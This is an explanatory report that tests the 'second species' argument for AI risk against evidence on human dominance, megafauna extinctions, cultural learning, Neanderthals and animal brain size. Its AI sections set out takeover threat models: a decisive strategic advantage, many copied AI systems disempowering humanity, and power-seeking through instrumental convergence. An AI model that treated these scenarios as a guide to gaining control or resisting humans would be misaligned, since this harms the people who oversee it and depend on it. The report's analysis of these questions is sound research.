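# Does greater intelligence lead to dominance in the long run?

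## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence rest on the claim that, among agents that share a world, the ones that think best, adapt most widely and act fastest end up shaping that world and deciding what happens to the rest. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, whether an animal, a person, a company or a machine. People who hold the claim usually point to humans, who are weaker than many animals yet decide where most of them may live. If humans hold this position because of their intelligence, more intelligent machines could take it from them.

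### History of the argument

Samuel Butler raised the prospect of machines taking control in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing referred to Butler's novel and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Both reasons concern what machines could accumulate over time more than how clever any one machine would be. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on the talk, discusses the remark alongside Turing's comments on intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. The article's title suggests that he may not have meant the remark as a plain forecast.

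The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison with other animals to a wide audience in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends far more on humans than on chimpanzees. He also addressed the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never switched humanity off, when they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better than humans can.

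Bostrom also argued that the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees must be small in biological terms. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two species from their last common ancestor, which is little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. So fairly minor changes to the brain took one lineage from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. This is a claim about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves with each gain in intelligence. Much of the worry about AI depends on those returns staying high.

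The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the same worry the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that gorillas have essentially no future beyond what humans "deign to allow" (quoted in a Cato Institute review), and asked whether people could keep their supremacy alongside much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gave the argument its usual name, the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, sets out a long version with six premises and a probability for each. His 2024 essay gives a very short version with one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species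 more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. Carlsmith calls the short version "very far from airtight logic" and offers it as an intuition pump.

### The premises, and where each could fail

The short version hides most of the work. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, sets the animal comparison out in numbered steps, while Ngo's premises mostly concern the machines. Put together, with one generalisation that the comparison needs spelled out, they come to this:

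1. Humans dominate the other animals.
2. They do so mainly because they are more intelligent.
3. What intelligence did for humans among animals, it would do for other agents among less intelligent ones.
4. People will build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
5. Those machines will pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human goals.
6. The machines will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

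The opening premise is the safest, though it is not absolute. AI Impacts frames it in terms of conflicts over land, which humans tend to win, and Carlsmith points out that humans' control over the fate of other species has limits.

Premise 2 is more open to challenge, because human success may owe less to individual minds than to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that generations improve beyond what one individual could invent. Carlsmith grants that a single uneducated human without help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Bostrom offers a partial answer by treating technology as the proximate cause of human power and the human mind as the ultimate cause. That answer works only if the mental difference between humans and other animals explains the culture.

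Premise 3 has simple counterexamples. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts adds that elephants do not obviously dominate moths. A defender can reply that intelligence leads to dominance only above some threshold, perhaps the level that makes language and complex tools possible. That would explain both counterexamples, but humans have already crossed that threshold, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans would be much weaker evidence about a gap between humans and machines.

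Carlsmith thinks a more important disanalogy is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower intelligent machines. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

The remaining premises concern AI in particular. In his conclusion, Ngo is most confident that people will build much more intelligent machines, less confident that such machines would gain control if their goals conflicted with ours, and least confident that they would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals at all. Humans succeeded, he writes, through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence, and a machine need not have such a drive. One standard reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Ngo thinks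 that whether machines would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, what constraints people place on them, and how well humans cooperate.

To find out where people disagree, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. They classified each premise as a definition, current fact, forecast, causal belief or value judgement. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but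 disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and a machine identified the premises from what they said, with two human coders checking its work for thirty speakers. Still, the finding gives a reason to look closely at premises 2 and 3, which are causal beliefs of a kind that, unlike forecasts, can be checked against past cases.

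### Intelligence, flexibility and speed

The best-known definition of machine intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also gave it a mathematical form. An environment, for them, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The agent's universal intelligence is then

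Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on reward. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, and each additional bit of description halves the weight of an environment.

That weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters for dominance because a world full of rivals who adapt to one another presumably takes a long program to describe, so it would count for very little in Υ. An agent could therefore earn a high score and still do badly among competitors.

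The claim is easier to test if its wording fixes the agent's starting position. Intelligence is the ability to find actions that achieve goals, across many kinds of situation, with given knowledge and resources. Flexibility is how wide a range of new situations an agent can cope with by learning or reasoning, without being redesigned. As AI Impacts notes, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone; it has no flexibility. Speed is how much thinking and acting an agent gets done per unit of outside time. In his TED talk, Bostrom contrasted neurons, which fire perhaps 200 times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times a second. But these are component speeds, and a machine may need a great many switching steps to do what a brain does in one.

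Capability is a broader notion than intelligence. It covers what an agent can do with its intelligence, knowledge, tools and access combined. Much of the AI risk literature is really about capability. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini say that the case for worry requires only systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power, not a unified notion of general intelligence. They suggest "supercapability" as a better word than "superintelligence".

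Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes how the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the definition in the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

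The claim is harder to test when it is about the intelligence of groups. A large group can outperform a small one because its members reason better together, or just because it has more members. If a country of fifty million defeats a country of one million, the victory is therefore weak evidence about the value of intelligence.

### The risk of a circular argument

Legg and Hutter define an intelligent agent as one that tends to reach its goals. If two agents want incompatible things and one of them regularly gets its way, this definition gives us reason to call that agent more intelligent. The claim that intelligence leads to dominance is then nearly true by definition.

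A commenter named Linch pressed this point in a discussion of Ngo's report. He imagined that in every environment, simple reasoning leads to an action worth 10 units, more sophisticated reasoning to one worth −10, and still deeper reasoning to one worth 20. By the behavioural definition, the agent that takes the −10 action is the least intelligent of the three, even if it uses more computing power than the agent that takes the action worth 10. Linch wanted a definition that lets evidence settle whether being smarter helps. He also raised a more realistic case, in which an agent that can prove it is less clever wins more trust from others and so does better than a cleverer rival.

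Ngo conceded part of this in his reply. He explained that the formal definition treats the agent's body as part of the environment, so extra muscle does not count as extra intelligence. But he agreed that it would be more useful now to define intelligence by cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, than by results. Carlsmith had already done so. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Bostrom, in his talk, instead described intelligence as a process that steers the future into a particular set of configurations. Under that description, a very intelligent agent shapes the world by definition, so there is no further claim to test.

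To count as evidence for the claim, a study must measure intelligence separately from success. A researcher can rank animal species by how well they solve unfamiliar puzzles, then look at how their populations fare. Or she can take two chess players of known skill, give the weaker one extra pieces, and see who wins. She cannot infer that conquerors were smarter just because they conquered. She has to separate intelligence from resources too, since wealth buys advisers, schooling and time to think, and so wealth alone can make an agent look clever. The sample must also include clever agents who lost, who are easy to miss because losers leave fewer records.

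### Two kinds of dominance

Dominance over the environment means being the main cause of how the physical world is arranged. Carlsmith's examples of human control are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. Dominance over other agents means being able to decide outcomes when others want something different, as people do when they clear a forest where apes live.

Changing the planet and overruling others often go together, but either can happen without the other. Cyanobacteria filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen, which changed the planet more than any mine has, yet they had essentially no intelligence and overruled nobody. A court can stop a construction company from building without building anything itself. So a large effect on the planet is weak evidence of intelligence, and a small effect is weak evidence of powerlessness.

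Dominance over other agents is also visible only where interests conflict. This somewhat weakens the example of the elephants and the moths, because the two animals want hardly any of the same things and so have had few contests for the elephants to win or lose.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that intelligence leads to dominance may be making claims that differ greatly in strength, and evidence for a weak version does little to support a strong one.

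The weakest version is an advantage claim that, other things being equal, the more intelligent agent gets its way more often. Contests between agents matched in everything but intelligence can test this directly. The claim can still be true if the more intelligent side loses most actual contests because it usually starts with fewer resources.

The tendency claim adds that over long periods the advantage outweighs differences in starting position, because small gains add up. For example, an agent that wins 51% of independent contests with equal stakes has about a 54% chance of being ahead after a hundred contests, about 73% after a thousand and about 98% after ten thousand. But this calculation assumes that the edge stays constant. If rivals copy the winner's methods (diffusion) or band together against it (balancing), the edge shrinks and may never outweigh the differences in starting position.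 A historical case therefore has to show a lead that lasted to support the tendency claim. LeCun's optimism, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, rests partly on the expectation that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead.

The much stronger takeover claim is that a single agent will gain control that nobody can reverse, through what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. No state or company has ever had such a lead, so history provides only indirect evidence about the claim, from how far past leads went and what stopped them. The claim also combines irreversible control with control by a single agent, and the first could happen without the second. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. His argument is about AI systems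 that together permanently disempower humanity, which many separate systems could do without any one of them ruling the others. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%.

### A modern human in the Stone Age

Ngo uses a thought experiment to distinguish having an advantage from being able to take over. Scientific knowledge makes people today far more capable than people of the Stone Age, but Ngo very much doubts that one modern human, sent back with nothing but current knowledge, could take over the Stone Age world. Using most modern knowledge requires the tools and cooperation of thousands of other people. The visitor might know roughly how to make steel, but would have no ore, furnace or helpers, and would not speak the language.

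The example is about knowledge, not intelligence, since the visitor's brain would be much like those of the people around him. A far more intelligent visitor might learn the language in a week and find uses for local materials that no human would think of. We can't tell from the example how much further that would get him. It does show that knowing more than everyone else is not enough to gain control, and that the last premise of the second species argument needs its own support.

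Ngo looks for that support in the fact that AI systems are software. Unlike a human mind, a program can run on many computers at once, and copying a trained system costs far less than training it. A visitor who could turn himself into ten thousand people, all with the same knowledge, could staff the mine and the furnace himself. Bales and colleagues call this route to power "supernumerosity", and they note that the copies would have to cooperate. The copies would also need computers to run on, which for now belong to people. Bales and colleagues also point out that people might hand over power voluntarily because capable systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

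## Did humans come to dominate other species because they are smarter?

The second species argument starts from the premises that humans dominate the other animals and that they do so mainly because they are more intelligent. Biologists have measured human dominance in several ways and gotten very different results. Some researchers attribute this dominance to human reasoning, and others to the knowledge that people copy from one another.

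### How dominant are humans?

The simplest measure is biomass, the total mass of the living things in a group. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies into a census of all life, which they put at about 550 gigatons of carbon. (A gigaton is a billion tonnes. Counting only carbon stops differences in water content from distorting the comparison.)

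| Group | Biomass (gigatons of carbon) | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | about 7,500 times |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 times |
| Arthropods (insects, crustaceans and relatives) | about 1 | about 17 times |
| Fish | 0.7 | about 12 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | about 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about one ninth |

Humans make up about one ten-thousandth of life on Earth by weight. The estimate for the total weight of bacteria could be off by a factor of ten, but even at the low end, bacteria would outweigh humans about a hundredfold.

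Biomass measures abundance, though, and a group can be abundant without controlling anything. Termites together weigh roughly as much as people do, and cattle weigh slightly more. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives the wet weight of cattle as about 420 million tonnes, against 390 million for humans. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them, and people decide when most of them die.

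The ratio of domesticated to wild mammals is better evidence of control, because people choose how many cattle, pigs and dogs to keep. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals weigh about 22 million tonnes. Domesticated mammals outweigh them 30 to 1, and pet and stray dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. So humans and the animals they chose to have now eat most of the food that land mammals consume.

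The figure for wild land mammals is uncertain. Population counts exist for only 392 species, about 6% of the total, and a machine learning model filled in the rest. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al.* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) objects that about 85% of that mass is in ten species, and that the method gives population sizes far above the scientific consensus. But even if those 158 species did weigh 55 million tonnes, livestock would weigh more than eleven times as much.

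Comparisons with the distant past are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild mammals has fallen by about five-sixths since before humans spread, while the mass of all mammals, including people and livestock, has roughly quadrupled. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the starting figure comes from a 2008 estimate, and that the media and campaign groups have largely ignored its uncertainty. If the ancient herds were larger than estimated, humans have displaced more wild animals and increased the total mass of mammals by less.

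### The loss of the largest animals

As humans spread around the world over the last 50,000 years or so, most of the largest land animals went extinct, among them mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Australia lost every land species above 50 kilograms.

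The two serious suspects are climate change and humans. Svenning and colleagues give three main reasons to doubt climate:

- Earlier ice ages were as severe as the last one but did not single out large animals. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years, through intense climate swings, and then vanished.
- Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, not on the edge of the ice.
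- The losses came at different times in different places: roughly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, from about 20,000 years ago in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

Human arrival fits these dates much better. Losses were worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human-like species to appear, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had long lived alongside human ancestors. Hunting would also explain why larger species were more likely to die out, since they breed slowly and cannot easily replace the animals killed.

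Genetic evidence from surviving species supports the same conclusion. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 living species from their DNA. It finds declines in 91% of them, and the timing fits human expansion better than climate.

Not everyone accepts a single cause. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* argues that each ecosystem likely faced its own mix of pressures. Archaeologists have also found no kill sites in Australia, where the losses were worst. Svenning and colleagues rely partly on their own earlier work, and Svenning also co-wrote Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, the first global test with country-level data. A large human role looks very likely, but the claim that climate hardly mattered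 is less secure.

Extinction is strong evidence of human impact but weaker evidence that humans got the outcome they chose. Even if humans were entirely responsible for the mammoths' extinction, that would not show that they outwitted the mammoths to get what they wanted, because hunters presumably did not want to run out of prey. The killing also did not need to be fast. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, and a population that shrinks by just 1% a year falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its size within a thousand years.

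Earlier human species were also capable hunters of large animals, but they did not cause losses on this scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to population density and culture. If they are right, it is unclear how much of humans' advantage came from individual intelligence.

### The cognitive niche

Steven Pinker's *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) gives the best-known argument that intelligence made humans dominant. Pinker begins with a puzzle from Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace believed that abstract intelligence was useless to ancestral humans and concluded that a designer must have supplied it. Pinker replies that such intelligence was extremely useful because it let people get past the defences of other species.

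*Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2013) gives poison, tough coverings, stealth and speed as examples of how plants and animals protect themselves. A species can improve these defences only through genetic evolution, which takes many generations, but a person who understands cause and effect can invent a trap in an afternoon. Pinker's other examples are weapons, driving game in groups and removing the poison from plants. *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), a summary of the argument, says this gives humans "a huge leg up in the human-environment arms race".

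In this account, intelligence, language and skilled hands evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Language lets one person's discovery benefit everyone nearby and makes group hunting easier to organise. Skilled hands let people put good ideas to use. A long childhood for learning and a long life in which to use that learning evolved alongside these abilities.

Psychologists who hold this view distinguish "dedicated intelligence", which solves the recurring problems of one environment, from the "improvisational intelligence" of humans. Improvisational intelligence is mostly what this report calls flexibility. If they are right, premise 2 of the second species argument is basically correct, and an agent that improvises even better than humans might do to humans what humans did to other animals.

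### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to live in even one habitat, and that people survive because they copy one another and so inherit a culture built up over generations.

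Both accounts include language and learning from others, but they disagree about where useful knowledge comes from. Pinker writes that people devise their methods "on the fly" and refine them within their own lifetimes. Boyd and colleagues think that people inherit most of their methods and often don't know why they work.

Their main example is winter on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where average temperatures fall to between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and trimmed the hoods with wolverine fur, which is easy to clear of frost. They built snow houses with long, low entrances that kept the heat in, and lit them with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a moss wick. They hunted seals by waiting motionless in the dark beside their breathing holes. A newcomer would have to get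 most of this right within days to survive.

The two accounts conflict over bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Pinker counts detoxifying plants among the achievements of reasoning. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, which defends the cultural niche, describes how lengthy soaking and toasting make the root safe to eat. Without full processing, harmful amounts of cyanide can remain after the bitter taste has gone, and the damage takes years to appear. An intelligent person who tried skipping a tedious step would notice nothing wrong, conclude that the step was unnecessary, and slowly poison her family. Here people do better by following tradition than by relying on their own reasoning.

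Whiten and Erdal take a middle position in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*. They ask how a medium-sized ape without claws or great speed could compete with specialist carnivores for large prey. They call intelligence and technology a "compelling, yet insufficient" explanation, and add cooperation, egalitarianism, mindreading, language and culture. In their view, these traits made hunting bands formidable by letting their members think together.

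### Toddlers against apes

If general intelligence separates humans from apes, the gap should appear across many kinds of task. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or working out what caused a noise. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a gaze or judging what someone was trying to do.

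On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, against 36% for chimpanzees and 33% for orangutans. The gap was especially wide when the task was to copy a demonstrated solution, which most children managed and most apes did not.

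This supports the cultural niche view, since the earliest large difference is in the ability to learn from others. But the demonstrators were human, which may have helped the children, and the children had already spent two years among people who constantly taught them things. The study also provides little evidence about adults. Adult humans reason about physical causes far better than chimpanzees do. The two sides dispute whether that comes from a brain that matures slowly or from years of copying others.

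### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Explorers provide a rougher test. Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 with two well-equipped ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and Boyd records in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit families had been raising children there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and brought his crew through safely.

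Franklin's men had human intelligence and about two years to learn how to survive in the Arctic, and they still died, so intelligence was not sufficient. But the comparison with the Inuit is imperfect. Boyd and colleagues mention that lead from the tinned food may have weakened the crew. The Inuit also hunted in small groups, and 129 men in one place might have gone hungry even with the right skills. The story also doesn't show that intelligence was unnecessary, since Amundsen learned skills from the Inuit in two winters that no chimpanzee could learn in a lifetime of lessons.

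The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland offer a better test, because the same population lived with and without certain tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The community lost its kayaks, its bows and arrows, its fishing spears and the long entrances of its snow houses. People remembered these things but could not recreate them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful local fish. Migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how to make the tools again. The community adopted the tools at once, and its population grew.

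Individual intelligence doesn't easily explain this, since nobody's brain had changed. The community remembered the finished objects and had good raw materials and a strong motive, but failed to reinvent them in two generations.

### Does population size drive technology?

If knowledge lives in groups, larger groups should be able to keep more of it. Joseph Henrich worked this out in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and a few surpass the original. The average skill then changes each generation by

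Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying errors lower skill, and lucky improvements, which are more common in a larger population, raise it. Skill grows only if the population size, N, exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β is higher for harder skills. The threshold is about 1,700 people for a skill with α/β = 8 and about 4,600 for a slightly harder one with α/β = 9. A population that falls below the threshold gradually loses the skill, however clever its members are.

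Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its people, who numbered perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived, stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern in ten other island societies. They counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools each had around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also tended to have more complex tools.

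Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the general claim in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the models depend on doubtful assumptions about whom people copy, and that the predicted effect can disappear when learners copy their parents instead of the best expert. They also pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers in which population size did not predict the complexity of toolkits. In some of these studies the environment was a better predictor, as one would expect if people who risk starvation invest in more specialised tools.

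A defender of the island evidence can reply that islands have clear boundaries, whereas the relevant population is hard to measure on the mainland because groups there learn from their neighbours. But ten islands are a small sample, and Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give up fishing, so the evidence that population size drives technology is only suggestive. The evidence that people cannot easily reinvent lost knowledge is stronger, because the Polar Inuit case does not depend on Henrich's model.

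### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the hardest case for the view that humans became dominant because they were smarter. Their brains were about as large as ours, they made tools and hunted big animals, and they had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main arrival of modern humans, though most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

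In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki took the standard equations ecologists use for two species competing for the same food and added a variable for each species' level of culture. In the model, a more advanced culture lets the land support more people, and more people can sustain a more advanced culture. Because of this feedback, a small group of modern humans could push out a larger Neanderthal population if its culture was far enough ahead. That lead could come from a better ability to learn, but it could equally come from history, even if the two species had the same minds.

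Modern humans may not have needed any advantage to replace the Neanderthals. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (2017), Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman treat Europe as having room for a limited number of bands. When a band dies out, another band, chosen at random from either species, replaces it. With no migration, a species that holds a tenth of the territory has a one in ten chance of eventually taking all of it. But modern humans kept arriving from Africa, while few if any Neanderthals went the other way. Modern humans could therefore return to Europe if they died out there, but there was no outside source of new Neanderthals. In the model, this means modern humans eventually replace Neanderthals, and for a wide range of plausible settings the process takes about as long as it actually did.

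The neutral model is a null hypothesis, so its success does not show that modern humans had no advantage. It also doesn't explain why the African population was large enough for migrants to keep leaving, which might be due to better tools or better minds. Still, the two models together greatly weaken the Neanderthal half of Bostrom's remark about the off switch, because Neanderthals could have lost to people no smarter than they were, without anyone planning it.

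### The long delay

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. They are about 300,000 years old, and the skulls held brains about as large as ours. For most of the time since then, humans were one moderately successful African mammal among many. In *From hominins to humans*, Sterelny (2011) discusses the archaeologists' debate about this gap between modern bodies and modern behaviour.

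Boyd and colleagues date the main human expansion out of Africa to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by about 13,000. But humans and their domesticated mammals have clearly outweighed wild mammals for less than a thousandth of the time our species has existed. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

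A supporter of the cognitive niche could say that brains kept changing in ways that their size does not show. The Jebel Irhoud skulls are longer and lower than ours. Such changes might explain the delay before the expansion out of Africa, but they cannot explain the change since 1850, which took only about seven generations. The supporter could also say that intelligence needs time to build up useful knowledge. That is plausible, but anyone who says it accepts most of what Boyd and colleagues claim.

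Bostrom argues that small changes to the brain took one lineage from using branches to building missiles. Those changes may have been necessary, but people lived with them for hundreds of thousands of years without building anything like missiles. The brain and culture may also have shaped each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that reliance on shared knowledge came first and favoured individuals who were better at learning and cooperating. In that case the human mind is partly a product of culture, and it is misleading to call it the ultimate cause of human power.

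The fairest reading is that humans needed unusual minds to begin accumulating knowledge, and that they then came to dominate mostly because of the knowledge they had accumulated. Premise 2 is true in the sense that chimpanzees could not have done the same, but false if it means that each person's ability to reason explains human dominance.

### What follows for machines that copy perfectly

The cognitive niche looks like the more worrying account for humans facing smarter machines, but its comparison between humans and their prey only partly applies to machines and humans. Humans beat other species because prey could respond only through genetic evolution. People can respond to a machine's new trick within days by changing a password, a law or a habit. Because both sides could improvise, the better improviser should have a smaller advantage, unless machines think so fast that human responses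 seem as slow to them as evolution does to us.

If the cultural account is right, a machine that is only cleverer than any one person should not be expected to dominate, just as intelligence did not save Franklin's officers from starving. It would have to surpass humanity's accumulated knowledge. However, machines can learn much of that knowledge by reading, and developers can copy a trained system without losing anything it has learned, whereas a person needs years to train an apprentice and may die before passing on the skill.

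In Henrich's equation, exact copying makes α zero, so no skill is ever lost and there is no minimum population for keeping one. Machines that keep backups could not lose skills the way the Polar Inuit did. But exact copying also makes β zero, because it never produces an improvement by accident. Progress then depends on what the machines discover by reasoning and experiment. Ten thousand copies of one system may all try the same ideas and miss the same answers, and so add much less than ten thousand different people would. Developers could restore some variety by training the copies differently.

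Very capable learners might also benefit less from culture. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, a recent modelling study, finds that copying others helps agents of intermediate ability most. The weakest agents give one another signals too unreliable to follow, and the strongest can manage without copying. The study uses simple simulated learners, so it is only weak evidence about advanced AI. But if the result holds more widely, individual intelligence could matter more among machines than it did among humans.

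Humans could also learn from machines, as they have from each other. Amundsen caught up with the Netsilik in two winters because they were willing to teach him, and the Polar Inuit began making kayaks again as soon as visitors showed them how. Learning from machines would likewise require methods that humans can follow and someone willing to explain them.

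## Do smarter and more flexible animals generally do better?

AI Impacts objects that elephants don't obviously dominate moths. This example compares only one pair of animals, but humans are also only one example. They have skilled hands, speech and long childhoods as well as unusual minds, and nobody can rerun their history without one of these. Comparing many species is a fairer test, because researchers can measure brains first and then see which populations do well. Most of this research is about survival, which is much easier to achieve than dominance.

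### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Brains use a lot of energy. An adult human's brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy, according to figures cited in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016). The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that large brains evolved anyway because they let animals learn or invent new behaviour, which protects them from changes that would otherwise kill them. When its usual food runs out, for example, a large-brained animal may work out how to get at something else, whereas a species with fixed habits can adapt only through genetic change. If the hypothesis is right, large-brained species should have their biggest advantage in places that are new to them or that change often.

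Large animals need large brains simply to run large bodies, so biologists compare an animal's brain with what they would expect for its weight. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, calculated the expected size from 2,062 species:

ln(brain mass) = −2.48 + 0.59 · ln(body mass).

A 100-gram bird is expected to have a brain of about 1.3 grams, and doubling the bird's weight raises the expected brain mass by only about half. A species' relative brain size is how far its brain mass lies above or below the mass expected for its body weight. This is a rough measure of intelligence, because large-brained birds do come up with new behaviour more often, but two brains of equal size can be organised very differently. The measure is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how well the species is doing,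 so it avoids the circularity of defining intelligence by results.

### Animals released in new places

For centuries people have released animals outside their native ranges, on purpose or by accident. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) used these releases as a test in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*. They counted a release as a success if it led to a lasting population, and left out any from the previous 20 years because the outcome might still change. They had brain measurements for 66 species, which accounted for about 440 releases, and about 77% of those succeeded.

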